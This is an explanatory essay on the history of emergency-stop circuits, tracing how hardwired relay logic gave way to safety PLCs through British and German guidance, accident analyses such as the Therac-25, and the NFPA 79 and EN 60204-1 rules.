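# From hardwired relays to safety PLCs: how software was admitted into machine stop circuits

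## How an emergency stop circuit works and how it can fail

An emergency stop is a control that lets a person halt a machine with one quick action, usually by hitting a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. The stop circuit is the whole chain of parts that stops the machine: the button or sensor, the logic, and the device that removes power. For decades engineers built hardwired stop circuits from switches, relays and wire, so the wiring determined what the circuit did. Industrial computers came to run most machines, but in the 1990s electrical standards in Europe and the United States still did not allow electronic logic in the most basic kind of emergency stop. In 2002 the standards began to allow programmable safety controllers if the makers could provide evidence about the hardware, how they had developed the software, and who had checked it. A similar question about evidence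 now arises for machine learning that decides when a machine must stop, and for advanced AI systems that people may need to stop.

### One press of the button

*Safety of machinery* (1996), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization known to engineers as ISO 13850, sets out the basic requirements for an emergency stop. It defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to avert a hazard or reduce an existing one. An annex divides the equipment that performs this function into three parts: the stop device, the part of the control system that processes the command, and the power control elements, together with any clutches and brakes that help stop the machine. The third part counts as emergency stop equipment even if the machine also uses it in normal operation.

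The operator of a conveyor with one motor sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller and presses the emergency stop button. The button contains a pair of contacts that have carried a small current all day. ISO 13850 requires positive mechanical action, for example a switch with positive opening. In such a switch, the movement of the button forces the contacts apart through rigid parts, with no spring in between that could break or be too weak. *Principles for the Design of Safe Control Systems* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia that goes back to the 1998 edition, notes that the switch opens even when its contacts have stuck or welded together.

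The button then latches in the pressed position and holds the stop command. It must not latch without sending the command, and if the device fails internally, sending the command takes priority over latching. Otherwise an operator could feel the button click into place and walk up to a conveyor that was still running. To release the button, someone must reset it by hand at the button itself. The reset may only permit a start, not cause one, and if people have pressed several buttons, they must reset each one. Some long machines have a pull-rope instead of buttons, and the stop must also trigger if the rope breaks or detaches.

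In a hardwired circuit, the logic consists of a relay, an electromagnetic switch in which current through a coil holds a set of contacts closed. Pressing the button cuts the current to the coil, and the contacts spring open. Those contacts feed the coil of a contactor, a larger relay for motor currents, so the contactor opens too and the motor loses power. The logic is so simple that an electrician can trace the whole sequence on a drawing.

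ISO 13850 gives the emergency stop priority over every other function in every operating mode, and no start command, intended or accidental, may take effect until the stop is reset. However, the stop must not disable anything that frees trapped people or weaken other protective devices. A magnetic chuck, for example, may have to stay powered so that it keeps its grip on the workpiece. The emergency stop is a backup, and designers may not use it as a substitute for guards. Door switches and light curtains (devices that stop the machine when somebody reaches through a row of light beams) provide the everyday protection. They often use the same kinds of relay, and most of what follows applies to them as well.

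How a machine stops depends on the stop category. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* explains that category 0 cuts the power at once, while category 1 cuts it only after the machine has come to a controlled halt. Category 2 halts the machine and leaves the power on. ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because both end by removing power. Under the standard, a risk assessment of the machine determines which of the two to use. Removing power can mean switching off a motor, releasing a clutch or blocking the fluid supply to a hydraulic ram.

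Category 1 suits machines that a motor can brake faster or more safely than friction can. Automation Primer's *Emergency Stops and Guard Circuits*, an engineer's account of common practice, describes relays with timed contacts. The drive gets a command to slow down, and after a delay the contacts open and remove the power. The account classes the slow-down command as a software measure and says that designers may add a hardwired brake or locking pin to it. So even in the era of hardwired stops, software could play a part in a category 1 stop, provided that a relay then removed the power.

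### Why the circuit stops on loss of current

Designers keep current flowing through a stop circuit as long as the machine may run, and treat the loss of current as the command to stop. A severed cable, a loose terminal, a burnt-out relay coil or a power cut then has the same effect as pressing the button. Designers avoid circuits in which the button sends a current to trip the motor, because a cut wire would go unnoticed until somebody needed to stop the machine. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft revision of ISO 13849-2, a standard on the design and validation of safety-related controls, still lists this "de-energization principle" among its basic safety principles. It describes a typical arrangement with normally closed contacts in the buttons, which conduct until somebody presses them, and normally open contacts in the relays, which conduct only while the coil has current.

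The draft says that the principle does not apply where loss of energy itself creates a hazard, for example because a clamp lets go of a workpiece. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the research institute of the German accident insurers, says that when a drive holds a load in a raised position, the designer has to provide for the load's safety with and without power.

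The circuit stops the machine when current is lost, so a broken wire or dead coil causes a safe failure, one that stops the machine unnecessarily and interrupts production. A dangerous failure leaves a safety function unable to act when it is needed. A safety function is any defined action that brings the machine to a safe state or keeps it there. A contact that will not open is a dangerous failure, and designing the circuit to stop on loss of current does not protect against it.

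### A welded contact in three circuits

When relay contacts switch a heavy current, the arc between them can melt the metal, and occasionally the contacts weld together. Suppose this happens to K1, the relay in the conveyor's stop circuit.

In a single-channel circuit, K1 is the only relay. If its contact has welded shut, pressing the button cuts the current to the coil, but the contact stays closed and the conveyor keeps running. The weld may have been there for months, because a relay that opens only in an emergency gives no sign of the fault while the machine runs. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, designers can make such circuits reliable, but not safe against even one failure. Reliability also drops with every part added to the chain. If each of six parts has a 99% chance of working, the chain has a 94% chance (0.99 to the sixth power). Even so, Automation Primer reports that builders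 had often used single-channel circuits for most machines, whatever the hazard.

A two-channel circuit adds a second relay, K2, and the motor current has to pass through the contacts of both. If K1 welds shut, K2 still opens when the operator presses the button, and the conveyor stops. If each relay has one chance in a thousand of being stuck on a given day, and the two fail independently, the chance that both are stuck is one in a million. But when somebody resets the button and presses start, K2 closes and the conveyor runs normally, so nobody has any reason to look inside the cabinet and find that K1 never opened. From then on the circuit has in effect one channel, and when K2 welds too, a year or five years later, the button no longer stops the conveyor.

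A safety relay closes this gap. Despite its name, it is a complete device rather than a single relay, though its basic module can be a force-guided relay. Phoenix Contact's *Force-guided relay* describes this component as a relay whose contacts are joined by a mechanical link. At least one contact is normally open and carries the working current, and at least one is normally closed and serves as a monitor. The link prevents both from being closed at once. If the working contact welds shut, the monitoring contact cannot close, and according to Avnet's *How can relays keep your electronic systems safe?* it stays open by at least half a millimetre. The monitoring contact's position therefore reliably indicates the working contact's position.

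The circuit checks for a welded contact at the next start. *What is a force-guided relay?*, an explanation by the manufacturer IDEC, describes a case in which K1 welds and K2 still stops the machine. The monitoring contacts of K1 and K2 are in series in the start circuit, so current can reach the coils only if both relays have dropped out properly. Because K1's monitoring contact is open, pressing the start button has no effect until somebody replaces K1. This prevents the machine from running with K1 welded, when a second failure, in K2, could leave the circuit unable to stop it.

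This arrangement checks the relays only when they switch, so an emergency stop that nobody uses for two years is not checked in that time. Under ISO 13850, designers should consider periodic testing for this reason. Both relays can also fail together, which engineers call a common cause failure. For example, if two contacts interrupt the same heavy current at the same instant, they may both weld. ISO's draft recommends staggering them so that one always switches without load.

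How well a stop circuit must withstand faults depends on the risk. EN 954-1, a European standard of 1996, sorted control circuits by their behaviour under faults into five categories, B and 1 to 4, which are separate from the stop categories. *Categories for Safety-related Control Systems in Accordance with EN 954-1* (Kleinbreuer, Kreutzkampf and colleagues, 1999) explains the grading. In categories B and 1, a single fault may disable the safety function, and the designer relies on good components. In category 2, the control system tests the function at intervals. In categories 3 and 4, the function must survive any single fault, and in category 4 it must also survive an accumulation of undetected faults. The ILO Encyclopaedia considers one channel with a positive-opening switch enough for a door on a line that assembles small plastic parts. The door of an injection moulding machine, where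 a closing mould could crush a hand, needed three channels under the European standard of the time. Two were electrical and monitored each other, and the third was mostly hydraulic.

### What a PLC does and what can go wrong in it

A PLC, or programmable logic controller, is the industrial computer that runs most machines. According to the online textbook Engineer on a Disk, it repeats a cycle in which it copies the state of all its inputs into memory, runs through the program once using only that copy, sets all its outputs to the results, and checks itself for faults. It does this 10 to 100 times a second. Using a copy prevents an input from changing halfway through a calculation. But if someone presses the stop button just after the PLC copies its inputs, the PLC doesn't register the press until the next copy, and it changes the output only at the end of that cycle. At ten cycles a second,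 the delay can approach a fifth of a second.

More importantly, the PLC changes what the button does. In the relay circuit, pressing the button interrupts a current, and the loss of that current stops the motor. When the button is wired to an ordinary PLC, it only supplies data, and the motor stops only if the input circuit reads the button correctly, the processor runs, the program contains the right instruction and the output circuit responds. Each of these can fail in a way that leaves the motor on. A transistor in the output circuit can short out and keep the contactor closed even when the program commands a stop. An input can stick at "not pressed", so that even a correct program acts on false data. If the processor hangs, the outputs may stay as they were. Designers guard against this with a watchdog, a timer that the program must keep resetting and that switches the system to a defined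 state if the resets stop.

An emergency stop can also fail because of a mistake in the program. A programmer may add a maintenance mode to the conveyor and forget to include the stop input in it. The button then passes every test in normal running but does nothing when a fitter presses it in maintenance mode. Later changes to the program can also disable the stop. Suppose a technician bypasses a faulty stop input during a night shift, meaning to restore it in the morning. In a relay cabinet the bypass is a jumper wire that a colleague may notice, but in a PLC it is an altered line of code, which is harder to spot. Tom Tomack, an engineer at a packaging machine builder, complained in Control Design's *NFPA 79* (2003), a trade article on the American electrical standard for industrial machinery, that a relay circuit has no external means of changing it, while a PLC is easier to modify, with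 or without permission. Other engineers in the same article praised this ease of modification as the great advantage of programmable systems. Kleinbreuer and colleagues ask for technical protection against unauthorised changes, such as storing the program in read-only memory, and for a record of every modification and its effect on the parts that nobody meant to change.

For these reasons, the ILO Encyclopaedia treated a single ordinary PLC without additional measures as unacceptable for safety functions. On simple machines such as lifts, the usual solution was to let the PLC run the machine and keep the safety functions in a separate chain outside the PLC. Self-testing controllers later widened the options, but ordinary PLCs are still judged much as they were. In 1999, Kleinbreuer and colleagues knew of no electronic or computing component that qualified as "well-tried" for safety purposes,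 and ISO's 2026 draft still says that PLCs and microprocessors cannot count as equivalent to well-tried components.

### Random and systematic failure

A welded relay contact is a random hardware failure, caused by wear or a component defect. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail this way, but tests on many relays give a failure rate. A forgotten instruction in the PLC program is a systematic failure. It comes from a human error in specification, design, software or maintenance, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do, so replacing the PLC with an identical one would not fix it. According to Hauke and colleagues, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating methods or the documentation removes such a failure.

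Either kind can be safe or dangerous, as four cases from the conveyor show.

| | Safe: the machine stops without need | Dangerous: the stop does not act when needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Random** | A relay coil burns out and the motor loses power | A relay contact welds and the motor keeps running |
| **Systematic** | A program error halts the conveyor whenever two sensors switch in the same cycle | The program leaves out the stop input in maintenance mode |

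Relay circuits have systematic failures too. An electrician can wire a button to the wrong motor, or a designer can choose a contactor too small for its load. But the wiring of one conveyor has few places for such a mistake, far fewer than a program has, and a person can check them all.

Duplication works well against welded contacts but largely fails here. John Brazendale of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls systematic and common cause failures the limiting factor on safety in redundant systems, because an error in the software specification makes both channels fail together. Hauke and colleagues give a hardware example in which a single overvoltage in the power supply makes both ordinary PLCs in a two-channel circuit fail at the same moment. One remedy is diversity, in which two programmers write separate programs for the same task and the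 system compares the results. The ILO Encyclopaedia suggests that if the results are identical, both programs can be assumed correct. Brazendale is more doubtful, because most mistakes lie in the specification, and two programmers who work from the same faulty specification will produce the same fault. His doubt seems better founded. In the maintenance-mode example, if the specification never mentioned the stop input, a second program would probably omit it too.

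Software does not wear out, and the ILO Encyclopaedia even calls correct software 100% reliable, but it is difficult to show that software is correct. A good service record helps less than one might expect. Kleinbreuer and colleagues report a set of conditions for calling a component well-tried in operation: ten systems in different applications, 10,000 operating hours, at least a year of use, no safety-related faults, and a statistical confidence of 95%. They ask for more hours where the risk is higher. Taken alone, 10,000 hours without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly one in 3,300 hours, which is less than five months of continuous running. The record also applies only to the version that was running and to the way it was used.

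### Who decides what may go into a stop circuit

In Europe, legislators set the aim and leave most of the technical detail to others. The Machinery Directive, which has applied to all new machinery since 1995, required control systems to be safe and reliable. Standards committees fill in the detail, and a machine built to a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the law. Committees of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), wrote ISO 13850 together, and publication needed the approval of at least 75% of the national bodies that voted. Test bodies, including the German institute where Kleinbreuer and his colleagues worked, then assess actual devices and circuits, and in the United States a controller needs a "listing" for its purpose. Inspectors see what people have installed. *Emergency Shut Down Systems in Onshore and Offshore Process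 Operations* (Pearson, 1992) is an HSE inspector's account of assessing shutdown systems in process plants against guidelines and industry standards. Roughly speaking, according to Control Design, American practice holds the employer responsible for a safe workplace, while European practice holds the machine builder responsible for a safe product.

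## What British and German authorities found in early computer controls, 1981 to 1990

Some process plants had digital control as early as 1964, but their engineers usually relied on simpler devices for protection. *Non Self Acting Safety Systems for the Process Industries*, Black's paper for EEMUA, a British association of large industrial equipment users, describes relief valves and switches that cut the power directly as enough in most cases. During the 1980s companies increasingly gave computers safety functions, partly to save money and partly because some designs were impossible without them. Fulton and Barrett argued in *P.E.S* for programmable safety systems on small batch plants, but noted "caution and reluctance" about using them. HSE in Britain and the standards bodies in Germany had to work out what a developer should show before people's safety depended on a program.

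### HSE's route from a booklet to a procedure

HSE began in 1981 with a small booklet, *Microprocessors in Industry*, which according to Black dealt mainly with machinery. Brazendale (1995) recalls in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* that the booklet pointed out how traditional approaches to safety would have to change once computers controlled plant and machines. HSE held an extensive consultation on three draft documents in August 1984, according to Bell (1986) in *Guidance on the Use of Programmable Electronic Systems in Safety Related Applications*. EEMUA suspended its own work on the subject to wait for the result. *Safety related programmable electronic systems* (Bell, Clark and Pearson, 1988) dates the published guidelines, which gave designers a procedure, to June 1987. HSE used the term "programmable electronic system" for any computer-based control, from a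 single microprocessor to a PLC.

Jones's *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant* lists the guidelines' six steps from HSE's perspective. For the conveyor with the trapped sleeve, the designer would first analyse the hazards and then identify what must protect people from them, in this case the stop circuit. The third step is to decide how dependable that circuit must be, and the fourth is to design it to that standard. The designer then audits the design with a series of questionnaires and finally checks that it meets the safety specification from the earlier steps.

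The designer had to consider three things throughout, which Black explains as configuration (whether the arrangement of systems suits the process), reliability (whether someone has done the appropriate reliability analysis) and quality (whether design, manufacture, installation and testing were all good enough for the reliability claimed). Software came under quality. HSE treated a software failure as a systematic failure, so the remedy was a better design process.

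Brazendale and Lloyd, in *The Design and Validation of Software Used in Control Systems*, count sixteen checklists with over 100 questions relevant to software, and reproduce one about the software specification. The designer answers each question yes, no or not applicable. The questions cover whether users, system designers and programmers took part in the design reviews, and whether someone other than the specification's writers checked it against what the users needed. They also cover whether the specification states what the program must do when an operator gives an unexpected command or when power fails and returns, and whether it gives the different requirements for each phase of operation.

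That last question might have caught the conveyor program that did not respond to the stop button in maintenance mode. However, the checklist's examples of phases are start-up, normal operation and shutdown, so a designer who had forgotten about maintenance could have answered yes in good faith. A completed checklist is useful evidence that somebody considered each point, but it doesn't establish that they got each point right.

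The guidelines had no legal force. Jones calls them "a code of good practice" and stresses that a company could use other methods if they were equally effective. An inspector who found a dangerous deficiency could suggest a remedy from the guidelines. If the company did nothing, HSE could prosecute it under the general duties of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 for the danger itself, not for departing from the guidelines.

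HSE's guidance did not apply to every machine with a computer in it. Black gives the example of a fast machine with a guard around its moving parts. If a switch on the guard cuts the power as soon as somebody moves the guard, the guidance does not apply, even if a programmable system runs everything else. If the owner replaces the abrupt cut with an orderly stopping sequence under programmable control to reduce downtime, the operator's safety depends on that sequence and the guidance does apply. Black advises designers to use as few such systems as possible because they need detailed assessment during design and procedures for maintenance. Keeping the hardwired switch therefore meant less paperwork as well as simpler equipment.

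### What inspectors found, and what the accident figures can bear

Ron Bell of HSE summarised the early findings in *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems*, a 1990s article in the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011). Companies had introduced computer control without thinking it through. Their specifications of safety requirements and their procedures for validating software were inadequate. Installation work was poor, and the documentation did not reliably match what was in the plant. Operating and maintenance procedures were not fully effective, and there was justified concern about the competence of the people responsible.

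Very little on this list is about the computers themselves. Jones, who gives an earlier version of it, writes that a "remarkable number of companies" did not adequately understand the systems they were using. A small chemical firm that understood its reaction but not the electronics might hire a contractor who understood only the electronics. Some managers assumed that problems would end now that a computer ran the plant. These are inspectors' impressions from field visits and accident reports, and Jones does not count how many companies had each fault.

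An accident in a chemical plant shows how such a gap in understanding could become a fault in a program. Brazendale and Lloyd take the account from Trevor Kletz, a writer on chemical accidents. The programmers had been told that if an alarm occurred, the computer should leave all control variables as they were and sound the alarm. The computer received a signal of low oil in a gearbox just after an ingredient had gone into the reactor. The program sounded the alarm and froze the controls, including the cooling water, which was still at a low setting. The reaction needed more cooling, but the operators were busy with the oil alarm, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety-Related Applications* (2011), an article by the German researchers Reinert and Meffert, adds that a faulty component had caused the oil signal. A random hardware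 failure therefore set off the sequence, but the program did what the programmers had understood the specification to mean. The plant had undergone a formal hazard study, but the people who carried it out did not know what went on inside the computer.

HSE's accident statistics came after the 1987 guidelines. Its older records often lacked detail on how a control system had failed, so it began to log such incidents more fully. Around 1989, Jones found that about half of the first fifty or so reports involved software problems, a category that included bad specifications and unauthorised changes. About a third involved how the computer presented information to operators, about a third involved maintenance, and only a tenth involved faults in the computer hardware. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because one incident can have several causes.

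The best-known figures come from HSE's study *Out of control*, first published in 1995. It assigns each of 34 incidents to the phase in which its primary cause arose. Brazendale gives the percentages, from which the number of incidents in each phase can be calculated.

| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44.1% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 14.7% |
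| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 5.9% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 14.7% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20.6% |

Bell reports that 60% of the failures had been "built in" before the system went into use. His figure probably comes from adding specification and design, which together account for 59%. Installation and commissioning also precede use, and including them raises the share to 65%.

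Brazendale warns that the sample is too small for statistically significant results. In a random sample of all control-system incidents, 20 out of 34 would be compatible with a true share of about 42% to 74%, but these 34 were not a random sample. Johnson and Bowell, in *Using Software Development Standards to Analyse Accidents*, later interviewed ten companies and organisations for HSE and found signs of under-reporting. One company had 750 incidents a year, investigated six in detail, and looked specifically for a failure of the electronic control system in one. Users often could not tell whether the control system had played any part. An incident therefore had to be serious or puzzling to be investigated closely enough to trace it back to a specification.

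The categories are a matter of judgement as well. An earlier HSE analysis, reported around 1991 in Jones's *Computers in Chemical Plant*, used eight causes instead of five phases. It put more than 20% under operation and maintenance combined, compared with 15% in the 1995 study. It put more than 30% under "poor safety integrity", such as a lack of back-up or safety devices, and just over 10% under poor specification of what the system should do. The 44% for specification in 1995 looks like roughly the sum of these last two categories. If so, "inadequate specification" covers two different mistakes, and the more common one was underestimating how much protection the hazard required.

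The study also cannot show that computers were more dangerous than relays, because it counts incidents without the number of systems in service, and its five percentages do not separate programmable systems from hardwired ones. It does support the narrower conclusion that many failures start long before anyone switches the machine on, and Brazendale cites separate studies of software development that found the same. HSE stood by the analysis in the second edition, *Out of control* (2003), and left the incidents unchanged. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, that edition only summarises 22 of the 34 incidents.

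About a fifth of the incidents came from changes after commissioning, and Johnson and Bowell describe a later fatal accident of this kind at an American gravel plant. A mechanic had started a mill to clear frozen material, and it ran until a circuit breaker tripped and cut the power to the PLC that controlled it. He then went back to work inside the mill, leaving its switches in the "run" position. An electrician reset the breaker to find out why it kept tripping, and the mill started with the mechanic inside. About three months earlier, somebody had modified the PLC program, which unintentionally made equipment restart after a power failure if its switch was on. Locking out the mill's power during the repair would have saved the mechanic whatever the program did, but nobody had done so. HSE's 1987 checklist included a question about the required action "on power down and recovery", but a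 design checklist only helps with later modifications if somebody goes through it again.

### A punching machine and a radiotherapy machine

Reinert and Meffert describe an accident with a computer-controlled machine that punched and nibbled sheet metal. Waste had collected in the working area, so the user activated the "programmed stop" and reached in to remove the waste. The push rod started moving despite the stop and severely injured him. The investigators found no error in the program and could not reproduce the movement. Other machines of the same type had shown similar irregularities, and Reinert and Meffert consider electromagnetic interference a plausible cause. Computers work with weak electrical signals, and one altered signal among millions can be enough to cause a malfunction.

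The evidence for interference is weak because it rests mainly on ruling out other explanations. An intermittent hardware fault or a program error that depended on rare timing would also be hard to reproduce. But the irregularities on other machines suggest a design problem. If interference was the cause, the machine was too sensitive to it, and Bell counts failures from environmental causes as systematic.

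For the user, though, the fact that the push rod could still move mattered more than the exact cause. A programmed stop tells the drive to stand still, and the drive evidently still had energy when that instruction failed. If opening a guard or pressing a button had also disconnected the drive, a corrupted signal in the computer could not have moved the rod.

The Therac-25 accidents are better evidence for a similar point, because investigators eventually found the software errors. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL, gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target,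 which a turntable first had to move into position. If the turntable was in the wrong place, this beam could hit the patient directly. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of the protection.

One error in the Therac-25 software depended on how fast the operator typed. If she entered X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, part of the program missed the correction. Two patients in Texas received overdoses in this way in 1986. The Therac-20 software contained the same error, but that machine's hardware interlocks stopped the beam, so the error was only a nuisance. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as accident records get, because both machines had the same error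 and only the one without those interlocks injured patients.

Another error was in a one-byte counter. While the operator set up the treatment, the program repeated a routine that added one to the counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. A byte can hold 256 values, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. In January 1987 an operator pressed the "set" button at one of those moments.

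AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had already reduced them. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, AECL could not reproduce the fault, suspected a small switch that indicated the turntable's position, and modified the hardware, but the overdoses continued. The investigators of the punching machine were in a similar position when they concluded that interference was the cause, although in their case nobody later found a software error.

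### Why testing was necessary but not sufficient

Much of HSE's procedure is needed because testing cannot cover everything a program might do. Reinert and Meffert show this with a short calculation for a simple control with 32 binary inputs and 1,000 different paths through its software. The inputs can form 2³² combinations, about 4.3 billion, so trying each combination on each path takes 4.3 trillion tests. At 100 tests a second, that is 43 billion seconds, or 1,362 years. The size of the program is realistic, since they put the software in safety devices such as light curtains at a thousand to several tens of thousands of instructions, usually with several hundred branches.

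The figure of 1,362 years depends heavily on its assumptions, starting with the test speed. At a million tests a second, the same tests would take 50 days. The calculation also treats every combination of inputs as possible on every path. In a real program, the inputs largely determine the path, and many inputs have nothing to do with stopping. A small stop function with four inputs and ten paths needs at most 160 tests, which take under two seconds at the original speed, so testing it completely is practical. Brazendale and Lloyd accept that where developers can test every path, complete testing may give as much confidence as formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a design meets its specification. The 1,362-year figure is still a good argument for keeping the safety program small and separate from the rest, and Reinert and Meffert recommend clearly separating safety functions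 from everything else.

In another respect, the calculation is too optimistic, because it leaves out any memory beyond what the 1,000 paths represent. If the program's response also depends on the previous combination of inputs, the tester has to try every pair of combinations, which would take about 585 million years even at a million tests a second. In the Therac-25, for example, a tester could have tried every input and every path once and still missed the error, because it appeared only when a one-byte counter had returned to zero.

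Brazendale writes that if the specification is wrong, no amount of testing at the end will find the problem. The tester compares what the program does with what the specification requires, so a reactor program that held the cooling water flow constant as instructed would have passed. Bell adds that different batches of the same microprocessor can behave differently, so a test result from one unit may not apply to another.

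Years of trouble-free operation can be just as misleading as tests. Brazendale describes one of the 34 incidents, in which a gas valve at a chemical plant opened by itself and the gas burst a vent line. The installers had left out one ground connection on a circuit card, so the card responded to commands meant for a different card. The fault had been there since the plant was commissioned six years earlier, but only a particular combination of plant states revealed it. A careful inspection before delivery would have found the missing connection.

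Testing was still necessary because it finds many errors, but Bell gave another reason why it was not enough. For software, unlike relays, there was no widely accepted method of calculating the probability of failure, so confidence had to come from the procedures that developers used in design, implementation and maintenance. HSE's own engineers knew that this evidence was indirect. Brazendale and Lloyd, who were working on graded integrity levels for software (a forerunner of the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508), listed as an open question how to match a probability of failure with a given development method. Jones concluded that it was wise to assume the software contained faults and to design the whole system accordingly. Where a failure could hurt someone, that meant a back-up that did not depend on the same program.

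### The German draft standard of 1990

Germany responded with DIN V VDE 0801, *Principles for computers in safety-related systems*, which appeared in 1990. The "V" marks it as a prestandard, issued for use before the committees had agreed on a final version. Reinert and Meffert cite it for dividing the developer's work into two parts. The first is to avoid failures, through measures during concept, development, installation and modification that help people find and correct mistakes before they affect the machine's operation. The second is to control the failures that still occur. A circuit contains many thousands of transistors, and the breakdown of one can disable it, so the computer must recognise such failures during operation and react appropriately. Reinert and Meffert add that both kinds of measures should become more effective as the risk increases.

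Under this division, the two kinds of failure need different evidence. A developer can show control of hardware failures on the finished product, for example by disconnecting a component and checking whether the controller detects the fault and switches off. Avoidance leaves much less to observe in the product, so an assessor has to look at specifications, reviews, test records and the handling of changes. HSE had asked for much the same under reliability and quality, but its inspectors mostly dealt with companies that were already using a system. The German draft let assessors judge a controller before anyone installed it. Brazendale noted in 1995 that TÜV, the German technical inspection organisation, was certifying safety PLCs to it although it was still a draft. Such a certificate could cover the controller, but not the specification that a machine builder would later write for it, and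 HSE had traced more incidents to specifications than to any other cause.

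## The rule that emergency stops be hardwired, 1992 to 1997

The electrical standards for machines, not TÜV's certificates, determined whether a machine builder could put a safety PLC into an emergency stop. The international standard was IEC 204-1 of September 1992, which had a European version, EN 60204-1. The United States had NFPA 79, from the National Fire Protection Association. ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard of 1996, sets requirements for the function regardless of the type of energy used to control it, but for electrical equipment ISO refers designers to IEC 204-1, including its clause 9.2.5.4 on emergency stops. A designer could therefore build a hydraulic stop from any parts that met ISO 13850's requirements, but an electrical stop also had to follow the electrical standard.

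### The wording

The edition of the American standard NFPA 79 that took effect on 15 August 1997 allows an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, depending on the application (NFPA, 1997). A category 0 emergency stop must have "only hardwired electromechanical components". It must not depend on electronic logic, whether hardware or software, or on commands sent over a network. In a category 1 emergency stop, the designer must ensure that power is finally removed and must use electromechanical components to remove it. The standard defines an electromechanical device as one in which electrical energy causes movement magnetically, which in a stop circuit means relays and contactors. Read literally, this definition excludes the emergency stop button, because it is moved by hand, but the committee almost certainly did not intend that.

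The clause thus ruled out both PLCs and transistor circuits with no program in category 0 emergency stops. In category 1, it restricted only the final removal of power, so software could control the slowing down. Control Design's *There's safety in machines* (2007) confirms that engineers understood the standard this way and considered software acceptable in controlled stops.

The rule was narrower than two later accounts claim, as the 1997 text of NFPA 79 shows. *All That Wire & Is It Safer* (Titus, 2009) states that NFPA 79 had required anything to do with safety to be hardwired. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* reports that emergency stops had to be category 0 until 2002.

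An early European rule, clause 12.3.5 of EN 60204-1, was milder. Gaskill (1994), in *Safety of programmable machinery and the EC directive*, describes it from HSE's point of view. The clause advised against relying on a single channel of programmable electronics and gave preference to hardwired electromechanical components for emergency stops. A designer who used programmable equipment anyway had to add other measures, such as diversity and redundancy. Under that clause alone, two different controllers that checked each other might have been acceptable. IEC published a new edition in October 1997, and the European version, EN 60204-1:1997, ruled out electronic logic in category 0 emergency stops, as NFPA 79 did. The similarity is probably not a coincidence, since NFPA lists the 1992 international standard among its references and describes its own recent editions as efforts at harmonisation.

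### A conveyor and a spindle

Suppose a designer in late 1997 has two machines to build under NFPA 79. One is a conveyor that stops within a second of losing power, so category 0 suits it. The other has a heavy spindle that would coast for a minute without power, but its motor can brake it to a stop in five seconds, so the designer chooses category 1.

| | Conveyor, category 0 | Heavy spindle, category 1 |
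|---|---|---|
| **The designer may build** | A button that cuts the current to a relay, which opens the motor contactor | A button that signals the PLC to brake the spindle and starts a timed relay, which opens the contactor after seven seconds |
| **The PLC may** | Receive a signal that someone has pressed the button | Control the braking, even over a network |
| **The designer may not build** | A button wired only to the PLC, whose program then switches off the contactor | A stop in which transistors in the motor drive make the final cut |

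NFPA 79 does not explain how to "ensure" the final removal of power from the spindle. A careful designer uses a timed relay that works independently of the PLC, so that power is still cut if the processor hangs.

If the PLC hangs just as the operator presses the button, the spindle may run at full speed for seven seconds until the relay cuts the power, and then coast for another minute. A category 0 stop would have cut the power seven seconds sooner. The relay ensures that the motor eventually loses power, but the spindle stops in five seconds only if the software is working. The rule therefore allowed software to do the braking on the machines where quick braking mattered most.

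The spindle also needed a category 0 stop, because NFPA 79 requires one on every machine and gives it priority over the other categories. The ban on electronic logic applied to this stop only if it served as the emergency stop.

### The argument for relays, tested

NFPA 79 does not give reasons for the restriction. The committee included a representative of Allen-Bradley, a large PLC manufacturer, so ignorance of electronics is unlikely to be the reason. The usual argument for the rule is that hardwired relay circuits, unlike software, fail in a few well-known ways, can be diagnosed with a meter, and are hard to change without anyone noticing.

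Relays have few kinds of fault. A contact can stick open or closed, a coil can burn out, and a spring can break. A guide from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, has long tables of well-tried components and safety principles for machine controls. Gaskill considers it impossible to identify all the ways a programmable system can fail, let alone test how each affects safety. NFPA 79 uses an international definition of "failure" that excludes items consisting only of software, so a program that ignored the stop button in maintenance mode would not have "failed".

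NFPA's emergency stop clause requires neither a second relay nor monitoring, although contacts are known to weld. The standard's sample drawings include a drilling machine controlled by a PLC. Its emergency stop button is in a relay circuit outside the PLC, and the PLC's outputs for motion get their power through that circuit. Pressing the button cuts power to those outputs whatever the program is doing. However, the spindle motor has only one starter, a contactor with overload protection. The clause permits this arrangement, but if the starter's contacts have welded, the spindle keeps turning after the operator presses the button.

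A technician who suspects that a contact has welded can check it with a meter. With the power off, a welded contact that should be open shows almost no resistance. No comparable test exists for a line of code. Nobody has a reason to measure a welded contact, though, while the machine runs normally. Faults that stop the machine are easier to notice but can still take time to find, as in Control Design's example of a large machine with 20 emergency stops in series. If all the connections run to one terminal strip, a technician can find the open contact in at most five readings by halving the circuit each time. Otherwise, he may have to walk along the machine and check each button. A PLC that reads each button separately can display which one has opened.

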